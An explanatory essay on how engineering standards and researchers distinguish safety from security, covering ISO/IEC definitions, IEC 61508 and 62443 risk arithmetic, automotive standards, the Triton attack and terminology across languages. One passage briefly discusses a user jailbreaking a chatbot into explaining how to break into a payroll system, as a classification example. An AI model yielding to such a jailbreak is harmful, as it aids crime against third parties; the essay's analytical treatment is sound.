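# Safety and security in AI: how blurring the two concepts shapes requirements, standards and tests

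## What is the difference between safety and security?

Safety and security are two kinds of protection from harm. Engineers usually call a machine, plant or program safe if it does not hurt people or damage its surroundings, and secure if it withstands people who want to steal from it, break it or take it over. Brakes that fail in the rain are a safety problem, while a stolen password is a security problem. Separate professions developed around the two ideas, and nobody has quite settled the boundary between them. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), note that feeling safe may differ little from feeling secure, that many languages use one word for both, and that academic definitions have not removed the ambiguity.

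The two terms are also used loosely in artificial intelligence (AI). Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe researchers and policymakers who use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably or inconsistently, and argue that the confusion can dilute research and misdirect policy. Whether it has done so depends on what the terms mean.

### Definitions from the standards

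Many of the formal definitions come from technical standards. A committee of specialists writes each standard to set out agreed requirements, methods or vocabulary, and a recognised body publishes it. Two of the main publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

A standard is voluntary until a legislature or regulator requires it in a rule, or a buyer writes it into a contract. A law can also accept a standard as one way of showing that a product complies, without requiring it. The definitions in a standard can therefore determine what a manufacturer owes its customers. On the cover of *Sécurité et résilience* (2020), a draft vocabulary, ISO reminds reviewers that such drafts may become standards to which national regulations refer.

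The usual starting point for defining safety is ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk which is not tolerable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, as Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), an essay on Chinese engineering vocabulary.

Risk has to be "tolerable" rather than zero because nobody can build a car or a chemical plant with no risk at all. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are acceptable. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E does this with a grid, reproduced in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes* (Ruault, Kolski and colleagues, 2016). The grid has five levels of likelihood, from frequent to improbable, and four of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each pairing is rated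 as a high, serious, medium or low risk, so a frequent but negligible harm can get the same rating as an improbable catastrophe.

For security, the corresponding text is ISO/IEC 27000. Strictly speaking it covers only *information* security, which it treats as the preservation of three properties. Ruault and colleagues put them in plain terms:

- **Confidentiality:** nobody can read a piece of information without permission.
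- **Integrity:** nobody can improperly change the information or the way a system processes it.
- **Availability:** people with permission can always get at it.

Zhao adds that the standard allows for further properties, such as authenticity and accountability, but most discussions of cybersecurity stop at these three.

Neither definition mentions an attacker. A flood in a server room destroys availability as thoroughly as a criminal who encrypts the disks for ransom. A car's steering poses an intolerable risk whether it is worn or sabotaged. The two professions conventionally treat safety as being about accidents and security as being about attacks, but these definitions don't require that division.

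The convention is still a strong one. A safety analysis starts from hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and Zhao lists the ones that safety engineers normally look for: component failures, design flaws, performance limits, outside disturbances, operator error and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse includes a driver predictably taking both hands off the wheel, but not a driver deliberately aiming at a crowd. The list does not include an opponent who deliberately pursues a goal and learns from failed attempts. A security analysis starts from that opponent and tries to identify what is worth attacking, who might attack it and which weakness would let them in.

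### National security

"Security" also has an older political meaning. Bieder and Pettersen Gould recount that until the end of the Cold War, the word was strongly tied to protecting the state from foreign states, and it concerned civilian industry mainly where a company contributed to military defence. Attention then moved towards sabotage and terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators and managers in hazardous industries spent far more time on malicious acts, and the US Congress approved a new Transportation Security Administration that November.

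National security is the protection of a state and its population against hostile powers, terrorism and serious crime. Cybersecurity protects computer systems, whereas national security officials may have to protect a country against a computer system or whoever is using it. If a foreign intelligence service steals an AI model, that is a problem for both cybersecurity teams and national security officials. If a terrorist gets useful advice from an AI model that nobody has broken into, that is a national security problem but may not be a cybersecurity one.

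The phrase "AI security" alone could mean any of these. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it stressed national security and criminal misuse, as Zhao reports. Those concerns are much broader than keeping hackers out of a model.

### Drawing the line by intent

The most common way to distinguish safety from security is to ask whether the harm was intended. Lin and colleagues use this distinction to define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of a system that stays resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. *The Opportunity to Regulate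 Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accident or losses, and security as freedom from adversarial failures.

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to explain why intent matters even when the damage is the same. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, and the noise may change part of it. So she also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation on the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's, he knows that something went wrong.

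For example, suppose Alice sends Bob the message 417 with a checksum, which is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. The digits add up to 12, so the checksum is 2. If noise changes the message to 457, the digits Bob receives add up to 16. He computes a checksum of 6, which doesn't match the 2 Alice sent, so he asks her to send the message again.

Suppose an adversary, Eve, intercepts the message and wants Bob to read 917. She changes the message, adds 9, 1 and 7 to get 17, and replaces Alice's checksum of 2 with 7. Bob's check passes, so he accepts the forgery. Because the rule for computing the checksum is public, anyone who can change the message can also compute a matching checksum.

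Real systems use better checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which takes the remainder of a kind of long division. With a 32-bit CRC, a message thoroughly garbled by noise gets past Bob only about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) times. But a CRC does not protect against Eve, because she does not pick her changes at random. She computes the CRC of her own message and attaches it, so the message passes Bob's check every time.

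Alice needs a computation that Eve cannot repeat. A message authentication code (MAC) computes the tag from the message m and a secret key k that only Alice and Bob share, so S = CRC(m) becomes S = MAC(m, k). Eve can still alter m, but without k she cannot compute the matching tag, and a blind guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

Unlike the checksum, the keyed code can detect deliberate tampering as well as random noise, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree on a key and keep it secret. It protects only the message's integrity. Alice has to encrypt the message to stop Eve from reading it, and no code can get the message to Bob if Eve cuts the cable.

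The best argument for using intent to distinguish safety from security is that an engineer who measures how a system copes with noise learns almost nothing about how it copes with an attacker, even though both may flip the same digits. Engineers can estimate the frequency of accidents from experience, but an attacker looks for the one case that the estimate left out. Ruault and colleagues even write that security cannot be proved, because nobody can know every attack strategy in advance, and that the most one can reach is a level of confidence that seems sufficient.

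### Drawing the line by direction

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, describe a different distinction, which Zhao takes up. In the classic usage for such systems, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. The environment is everything outside the system, including passengers, bystanders, other machines, weather and rivers. Bieder and Pettersen Gould find both this distinction and the one based on intent in the academic literature.

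Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm is practical because an investigator can often see what was damaged long before anyone knows why, and without knowing anyone's intent. But the answer depends on where the system ends. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of robotaxis that shut down for safety reasons and then stand in the road, blocking emergency vehicles. An engineer who considers only the car and its passengers would see a safe stop, while one who considers the whole street would see a system harming its surroundings.

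Stolen medical records are a similarly awkward case, because the data was inside the system but the people harmed by the theft are outside it. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity* treats the theft of personal information as having no direct safety element, which matches ordinary usage. The direction of harm alone does not clearly lead to that conclusion. Zhao concedes that the contrast is a concise way to view the difference, not a complete definition.

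### The SEMA framework

Since both distinctions are in use, two engineers can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether to call it a safety or a security incident. To make such hidden differences explicit, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of the two terms, identified the main distinctions, and built a framework onto which any field's usage can be mapped. The name SEMA abbreviates two contrasts, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. When they mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, they found inconsistencies and overlaps.

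The framework thus crosses direction with intent. Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe work that combines the two and adds one more possibility, a system that harms itself. Three directions and two kinds of cause make six combinations. For a self-driving car they might look like this:

| | Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| **Surroundings harm the car** | Lightning destroys its electronics | A hacker installs altered software |
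| **The car harms its surroundings** | It misreads the road and hits a cyclist | A hijacker steers it into a cyclist |
| **The car harms itself** | A software fault overheats the battery | Malicious code in one component disables another |

Both lines class a hacker altering the software as security and the car misreading the road as safety. The lightning strike is safety by intent, because it is an accident, but security by direction, because the damage runs inwards. Calling it security sounds odd to most people, but power engineers have long called a grid secure if it can lose a power line or a generator without blacking out, whether or not anyone attacked it. The hijacked car is security by intent and safety by direction. The simple version of the direction line doesn't classify the car that damages itself.

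A grid like this shows where to expect arguments over the two terms, but not which usage is correct. For AI, the important square is the hijacker's, where someone deliberately uses a system to harm other people.

### Three test cases

Suppose an attacker gets past the check on a car's remote software updates and installs a version that changes the threshold at which the car treats a shape as an obstacle. (Zhao uses nearly this scenario.) The car then runs over a pedestrian. If we distinguish safety from security by intent, the whole case is a security matter. If we distinguish them by the direction of harm, the attacker's harm to the car is a security matter and the car's harm to the pedestrian is a safety matter.

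Lin and colleagues also discuss a hijacked vehicle, and they call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. This separates the two by direction, although they say they draw the line by intent. Under their own definition, safety covers unintended harm, and the hijacker may well have intended the crash. They could reply that the manufacturer did not intend it, but manufacturers hardly ever intend an attack, so almost every successful attack with a victim would also be a safety failure. The inconsistency is understandable, since few people would say that safety was not at issue when a pedestrian has been killed.

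Something similar happened at a German steel mill in 2014, according to *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017). Attackers tricked their way into the mill's control systems and changed them so that the plant was no longer safe. The paper criticises organisations for typically assessing safety risks and security risks independently. A safety team that considers only accidents would have missed the risk of this attack, and so would a security team that considers only data.

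A diagnostic model trained mostly on data from one group of patients can miss tumours in another. This bias is a safety problem whether the distinction is based on intent or on the direction of harm, because nobody intended it and the system harms people outside it. Lin and colleagues use a similar case to show that a system can be secure against data breaches and still be unsafe.

People can agree on whether to call a problem safety or security and still disagree about what counts as harm. Anyone would count a missed tumour as an injury. It is less clear whether a model causes harm when it moves one group of patients further down a waiting list and nobody's health measurably suffers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that harm has to include more than injury and death, and Lin and colleagues include psychological and systemic harm. A developer with a narrower view could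 accept both ways of distinguishing safety from security and still maintain that the waiting list is a question of fairness, not safety.

The case also shows a weakness in sorting failures by intent. If someone had caused the same bias by tampering with the training data, the model would give the same wrong answers and the same patients would suffer, but the failure would count as a security failure instead of a safety failure. A hospital that notices the missed tumours may be unable to tell whether anyone tampered with the data. When failures are sorted by direction, the harm to patients is a safety matter in both versions, and any tampering is an additional security matter.

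**A chatbot that helps a criminal.** Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a company's payroll system, and gets an answer by using a jailbreak, an input built to get around the model's training to refuse. Lin and colleagues class this misuse as a security matter, since an adversary has deliberately exploited a weakness. If safety and security are instead distinguished by the direction of harm, the jailbreak can count as harm to the system, which is a security matter, but the break-in that follows harms the outside world, which is a safety matter.

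Now suppose the user simply asked, without a trick, and the chatbot, working normally, answered. The definition of AI security that Lin and colleagues propose does not cover this case, because nobody attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. Their definition of AI safety covers unintended harm, but the user intended this harm from the start. The safety definition could still cover the case if only the developer's intentions count. Their list of mechanisms suggests this reading, since it puts content moderation filters under safety. But the dispute is then about whose intentions count rather than whether the harm was an accident.

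The answer is simpler if we classify by the direction of harm. The system's output harmed someone outside it, so this is a safety problem. As Lin and colleagues themselves point out, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also includes in safety the prevention of AI "being used for nefarious purposes", and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

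A national security official would probably call the same conversation a security matter, with or without a jailbreak, if the crime were serious enough. The official is protecting the public, and it makes little difference to the public whether the criminal tricked the chatbot or simply asked it for help.

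## Why do industrial standards treat safety and security separately, and where do they collide?

Industrial engineers faced the boundary between safety and security long before chatbots existed, and they wrote separate standards for the two. A chemical company follows IEC 61508, or a standard based on it, to show that its emergency shutdown system works, and IEC 62443 to show that outsiders cannot reprogram that system. Different groups of specialists wrote the two standards, and different people usually apply them.

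Industrial standards treat safety and security separately partly for historical reasons. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the first formal risk analyses to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Numerical limits like this suit pumps and valves, which wear out at rates an engineer can look up. Industrial control equipment also used to have few outside connections. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), links the growing concern about attacks to the spread of connected and wireless equipment.

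### How IEC 61508 works

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. In a reactor vessel, a sensor that detects overheating and a valve that then cuts off the supply provide functional safety. Thick steel walls also make the vessel safer, but they don't count as functional safety because they are not a control or protection system.

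*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on what the standards require, uses the example of a reactor whose chemicals give off heat as they react. Engineers first list the hazards, such as too much of a chemical flowing in and overheating the vessel. They estimate the risk from each and compare it with the risk they are prepared to accept. If the risk is too high, they redesign the plant to avoid as much of it as possible and add safety functions to deal with the rest. One such function could close the reactor's inlet and open its vents whenever the temperature rises too far.

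Suppose the reactor would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and the company accepts at most one accident in 2,000 years. The safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 200, so it may fail at most 0.5% of the time. That requirement falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2, one of four grades for how rarely a safety function may fail.

The first three columns below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by The 61508 Association, a group of companies that use the standard. The hourly rates come from a poster by the manufacturer PR electronics.

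| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so it is judged by whether it works when needed. The hourly failure rate applies to functions used frequently or constantly, such as steering.

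Engineers estimate whether a design reaches its SIL by adding up the failure probabilities of its parts. The Association's example is a system that protects a pipe from excess pressure, with three pressure sensors, a controller with spare modules, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Each valve has about 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Staff test the valves once a year, so a hidden failure lasts about half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying the failure rate by this duration shows that each valve has a hidden failure about 0.9% of the time. If the valves failed independently, both would be broken only about 0.01% of the time.

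But two identical valves in the same corrosive gas, serviced by the same technician, may well fail together. The 61508 Association assumes that a tenth of failures affect both valves. A tenth of 0.9% is 0.09%, which brings the pair's chance of failure to about 0.1%, ten times the figure for independent valves. The whole system then fails about once in 777 demands. After allowing for a higher rate of shared failures among the sensors and for tests that miss some faults, the Association gets one in 295. That is still SIL 2, but shared causes account for most of the valves' contribution to the chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a failure.

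Software doesn't wear out, so this kind of arithmetic does not work for it. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, states that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Instead, it sets rules for avoiding and controlling mistakes. A company that has followed all of them may claim that its safety function meets the target, so a SIL for software mostly describes how carefully people worked.

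### Grading the attacker

IEC 62443 also has four levels, called security levels (SLs). They describe the attacker that a system should be able to withstand.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
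| SL 4 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and high motivation |

Protecting against a former employee who tries old passwords requires roughly SL 2, while protecting against an intelligence service with a year to prepare requires SL 4. Engineers divide a plant into zones, choose a target level for each, and control the connections between them. The reactor's safety controller would normally have its own zone, separate from the office computers.

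A shutdown function with safety integrity level (SIL) 3 does not automatically have security level (SL) 3 protection, even though the numbers match, and no formula converts one scale into the other. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, looked for a connection between such scales in aircraft and space systems. For accidents, they found general agreement that the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be and the more demanding the development work. For attacks, the assessment also depends on the attackers' motives, skills and equipment, and on whether anyone has disclosed a weakness, none of which the manufacturer controls.

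One aviation scheme grades a security measure by how far it lowers the likelihood of a successful attack, on a five-point scale from frequent to extremely improbable. A measure that moves a threat three steps, from frequent to extremely remote, earns level B, the second-highest grade. The grade therefore depends on someone's judgment of how likely a successful attack was without the measure.

The lack of statistics on attacks only partly explains why the fields are kept apart, because nobody can count future programming mistakes either. IEC 61508 already deals with software by grading the work that went into it, and security engineers could do much the same. Security differs in that attackers look for ways around new defences.

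### Three standards for one car

Carmakers divide the work among three standards. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cases where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, including reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver. ISO/SAE 21434, a joint standard with the engineering association SAE International, covers cybersecurity.

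The car industry has separate standards for different causes of the same danger. If a car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it, the driver behind is at risk whatever the cause. ISO 26262 applies if a chip in the brake controller has failed. ISO 21448 applies if the camera is working but the software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. ISO/SAE 21434 applies if somebody has sent the brakes a false command through the car's mobile connection.

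ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity (1 to 3), by how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and by how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The resulting grade matches the sum of the three scores. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest grade, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Losing the brakes at motorway speed might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A failure that is as severe and as hard to control, but matters only in a situation that scores 2 for frequency, totals 8 and gets a B.

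That discount makes sense for accidents, because a random fault is unlikely to coincide with a rare situation, but an attacker can wait for one. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers therefore rate the damage an attack could do to safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy, and then estimate how feasible the attack is from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take.

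The three standards do overlap. ISO/SAE 21434 includes safety among its categories of damage, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires carmakers to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. Some cases still don't fit any of them well. If a prankster puts stickers on a stop sign and the car fails to recognise it, no part has broken and nobody has entered the car's computers. The camera system has reached the limits of its performance, which suggests that ISO 21448 applies, but the prankster caused the failure deliberately, and ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

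### What an intruder does to the calculation

The reactor shows what can go wrong when a safety calculation leaves out attackers. It overheats dangerously once in ten years, which is 0.1 times a year, and the shutdown fails 0.5% of the time:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning the shutdown is no more likely to fail when the reactor overheats than at any other time. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes three things an intruder could do to such a plant: cause a hazard, make a hazard more frequent, or stop a safety function from working. Each affects the result differently.

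Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of making the reactor overheat, but cannot interfere with the shutdown. The shutdown stops malicious overheating as well as accidental overheating, so the intruder adds 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 accidents a year, and the plant now has an accident about once in 1,800 years.

If an intruder stays in the system and overheats the reactor every month, the shutdown has to work 12 times a year. With a 0.005 chance of failure each time, the expected number of accidents is 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years, even though the shutdown is still as reliable as the engineers calculated.

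Now suppose the intruder can both overheat the reactor and disable the shutdown, and succeeds with a probability of 1% a year. Every success leads to an accident, so there is no 0.005 to multiply by:

0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.0105 accidents a year, or about one in 100 years.

Better safety equipment hardly helps. A SIL 3 shutdown that fails 0.05% of the time would reduce the accidental part to one in 20,000 years, but the total would still be about one in 100 years. In the valve example, shared causes made a tenth of failures hit both valves. An intruder is a more extreme shared cause, because a successful one defeats both layers of protection every time.

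The 1% is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. With 0.1%, the plant would have an accident about once in 670 years, and with 10%, about once in ten years. The valve failure rates came from a published collection of reliability data, but there is no comparable source for attacks on one particular reactor. The reasons Blanquart and colleagues give also suggest that past attacks would be a poor guide. The rate could change as soon as somebody publishes a flaw in the controller.

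The calculation is more useful in reverse. For intruders to add no more risk than accidents already do, their chance of success has to stay below 0.05% a year, and no plant could show that from its own records.

### What IEC 61508 requires about malicious acts

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a foreseeable security threat, they "should" analyse it, then look for vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a company can skip these steps and still comply.

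IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. Since 2016 it has required a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* still finds both standards inadequate against weaknesses at nuclear power plants that the research institute Chatham House recorded in 2015. Operators had plugged their phones into control-room USB ports to charge them. In 1992, a contractor working remotely unknowingly loaded malware into a control system through a private connection, and the care taken in building that connection helped the malware get in.

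Engineers disagreed about how the third edition of IEC 61508 should treat cybersecurity. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, proposed changing the two "shoulds" to "shalls" and requiring companies to meet the resulting security requirements. A rival proposal would have excluded cybersecurity analysis from the standard. When a committee draft came out, a post on the same list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out".

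The text that went to the final vote is a compromise. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the text has requirements about malicious acts only in the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to IEC 62443 for the rest. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

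There is a reasonable argument for limiting what IEC 61508 says about cybersecurity. Ladkin himself did not want the standard to explain how to do cybersecurity, because other publications can do that, but he wanted it to require that somebody does the work. The 2025 draft calls protective measures "essential" once an assessment has found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but it excludes the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system.

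Other standards have similar gaps. Schnieder, Schnieder and Ständer note in *Railway Safety and Security* that the European railway standard EN 50126 describes security as resilience to vandalism and unreasonable human behaviour, but excludes it from its scope. OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, part of a specification for sending safety messages between machines, also leaves security to IEC 62443. Its compliance tests also exclude security, on the assumption that the underlying communication system is already secure enough.

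### How IEC TR 63069 joins the two fields

IEC TR 63069 explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It keeps safety and security in separate "domains", one for each standard, whereas some engineers have tried to combine them in a single argument. It connects the domains through a "security environment", defined as an area where all relevant security countermeasures "are in place and effective". Security engineers are responsible for creating this environment, and safety engineers then evaluate their safety functions on the assumption that it works.

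For the reactor, this means changing the intruder's 1% to zero, which brings the answer back to one accident in 2,000 years.

Dividing the work this way has advantages, since safety engineers are rarely experts on attackers and every engineering calculation has to assume something. The report also recommends weighing safety and security against each other in a broader risk assessment. But Ladkin objects that there is "a lot wrong" with assuming effective cybersecurity while evaluating safety functions. Martyn Thomas's *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020) calls the report a misleading guide to what safety-critical systems need. A reply to Ladkin on the mailing list, *IEC TR 63069*, raises the practical problem that, if safety engineers ignore security, security engineers may not know which of their countermeasures could make the plant less safe.

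The two groups may also misunderstand each other. The report acknowledges that documents can define "safety", "security" and "risk" differently, and lists 12 terms with multiple definitions. Ladkin counts around 60 such terms across IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and judges that about half of them differ moderately or significantly in meaning.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, were designed to shut down equipment when conditions became dangerous. The attackers moved through the plant's networks to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and from there they installed malware now known as Triton. A physical key on each controller can block such changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming.

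The plant shut down unexpectedly in June and again in August. Triconex controllers run three processors side by side and compare their results, so a single faulty processor cannot cause a wrong decision. In August the attackers' code caused one of these checks to fail, and the controllers stopped the process. Nobody was hurt. FireEye, a security company that investigated, made the attack public in December 2017 and concluded that the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by mistake while preparing to cause physical damage. In 2022, American prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

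Certifiers had approved these controllers for functions up to SIL 3. That approval was not wrong, but it covered failures and design mistakes, not someone replacing the program. The safety design caught the attack only because the malware was faulty. We cannot estimate from a single case how likely such attacks are, so this one does not justify the 1% in the reactor example. But it shows that an intruder can reach the equipment counted as the last line of defence in a safety calculation, and that a plant can lack an effective security environment without anyone noticing.

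### Patching against recertification

Even when the safety and security teams know about each other's concerns, they may want opposite things. When a manufacturer releases a fix for a security flaw, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so the security team wants to install the fix within days.

The safety team has good reasons to wait. Under IEC 61508, engineers who modify a safety system must analyse what the change could affect, return to the relevant stage of development, and repeat the checks from there. If an outside body has certified the controller with one software version, the new version may need another assessment. Many refineries also stop completely only once every few years, so the team may have no convenient time to install the fix and test the whole shutdown.

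Both teams could be right, because an unpatched controller might let in an intruder, while a hurried patch might contain a mistake that stops the valve from closing, which nobody would discover until the reactor overheated. A common compromise is to leave the controller unpatched for now and put a barrier in front of it. One example is a data diode, a glass fibre with a laser at one end and a reader at the other, which lets measurements out of the plant but physically cannot carry anything back in. The barrier lets the plant delay the patch, but the plant's safety then depends on it, and engineers still need some way in to do maintenance.

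### AI in safety functions

Machine learning makes this conflict harder to resolve, because retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns that continuously improving a model undermines efforts to demonstrate its safety, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

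The report covers AI inside a safety function, such as a camera that stops a robot when somebody comes too close; conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a light barrier that stops an AI-controlled robot; and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. When the report came out, established safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. Engineers normally write safety software from a specification and check it against that specification, whereas a machine-learning model gets much of its behaviour from data.

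To deal with this, the report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but suitable additional methods are available. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 adopts this approach and applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with additional requirements from a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software.

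Only about two of TR 5469's more than 60 pages cover security. One passage is on resilience to malicious inputs, including attacks on AI models, and the other is on protecting data and parameters. The report uses the functional safety definition of risk, which concerns physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment. The prankster's stickers would therefore be relevant because they could cause a crash, while stealing a model would be relevant only if the theft led to one of these harms.

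TR 5469 is informative, so it has no requirements for companies to meet, but its successor, TS 22440, will. DIN, the German standards institute, lists part 1 as requirements and part 2 as guidance on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will contain examples. The British standards body, BSI, says the project includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

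According to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3 was still a committee draft in the spring of 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication. The delay matters to manufacturers because the draft of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II technology.

Carmakers are getting separate rules for AI as well. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for ISO 8800-2, which will set general requirements for AI safety in road vehicles. The series addresses unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors". That phrase alone does not make clear whether deliberate tricks are included, since a car that misreads a stop sign because of stickers has also made an AI error.

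## What happens in languages that use one word for both?

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, as do *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese, *säkerhet* in Swedish and *anquan* (安全) in Chinese. German engineers add a qualifier to distinguish the two. In a chemical company, *funktionale Sicherheit* is the subject of the safety standard, IEC 61508, and *IT-Sicherheit* is the subject of the security standard, IEC 62443. A German who hears only that a plant has a *Sicherheitsproblem* can't tell whether the problem is a fault or a deliberate attack.

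Sometimes the two meanings call for opposite designs. Ruault and colleagues give the example of a building's doors, which should stay open in an accident so that people can get out ("fail safe") but stay shut to keep intruders out ("fail secure"). The article is in French but uses the English phrases. A German builder whose specification required only that the doors fail in the *sichere* position would have to ask whether that meant open or shut.

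### Is English unusual in having two words?

Spiekermann, an information systems researcher, writes that most languages do not differentiate between safety and security, and gives German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish as examples. Global Symbols has more examples in its *safety,security* entry, which labels a single pictogram in 15 languages besides English. Eleven of the labels are one word, including the Polish, Russian, Hungarian and Italian ones. French is also among the eleven even though it has two words, so the list is not a reliable count of languages that use one word for both.

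Four languages on the list have two labels. The Afrikaans pair, *veiligheid* and *sekuriteit*, is close to the English one. In Norwegian and Swedish the second word is *trygghet*. According to nordics.info's *Tryghed and Security in Scandinavia*, translators usually render it as "security" or "safety", but it evokes home, familiarity and trust. The word separates a feeling from a condition, rather than accidents from attacks. For example, a Swede can lack *trygghet* in a park with no muggers or loose paving stones.

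Arabic speakers generally use *salāma* for safety, as in traffic safety, and *amn* for security, as in national security, but the distinction isn't strict. The *Security* page on the translation site WordToolSet lists both words for the condition of not being threatened.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, and which one means safety depends on the field. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means safety. At a hearing of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, a speaker said that *sûreté* concerns how a plant operates and *sécurité* concerns malicious acts, with "safety" and "security" added in brackets in the official record. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same pair in the title of its French glossary, *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA* (2024), and Ruault and colleagues use the words this way for engineered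 systems in general.

Other industries reverse the two terms. The French publicity for Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book translates *sécurité* as "safety" and *sûreté* as "security". The business school EGE also uses *sûreté* for protection against theft, espionage and terrorism. At French airports, the staff who screen passengers are called *agents de sûreté*.

| French usage | Protection against accidents | Protection against attacks |
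|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
| Systems engineering (Ruault and colleagues) | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
| Hazardous industries | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Corporate security | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Aviation | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |

A nuclear engineer who takes a job at an airport therefore has to swap the two words.

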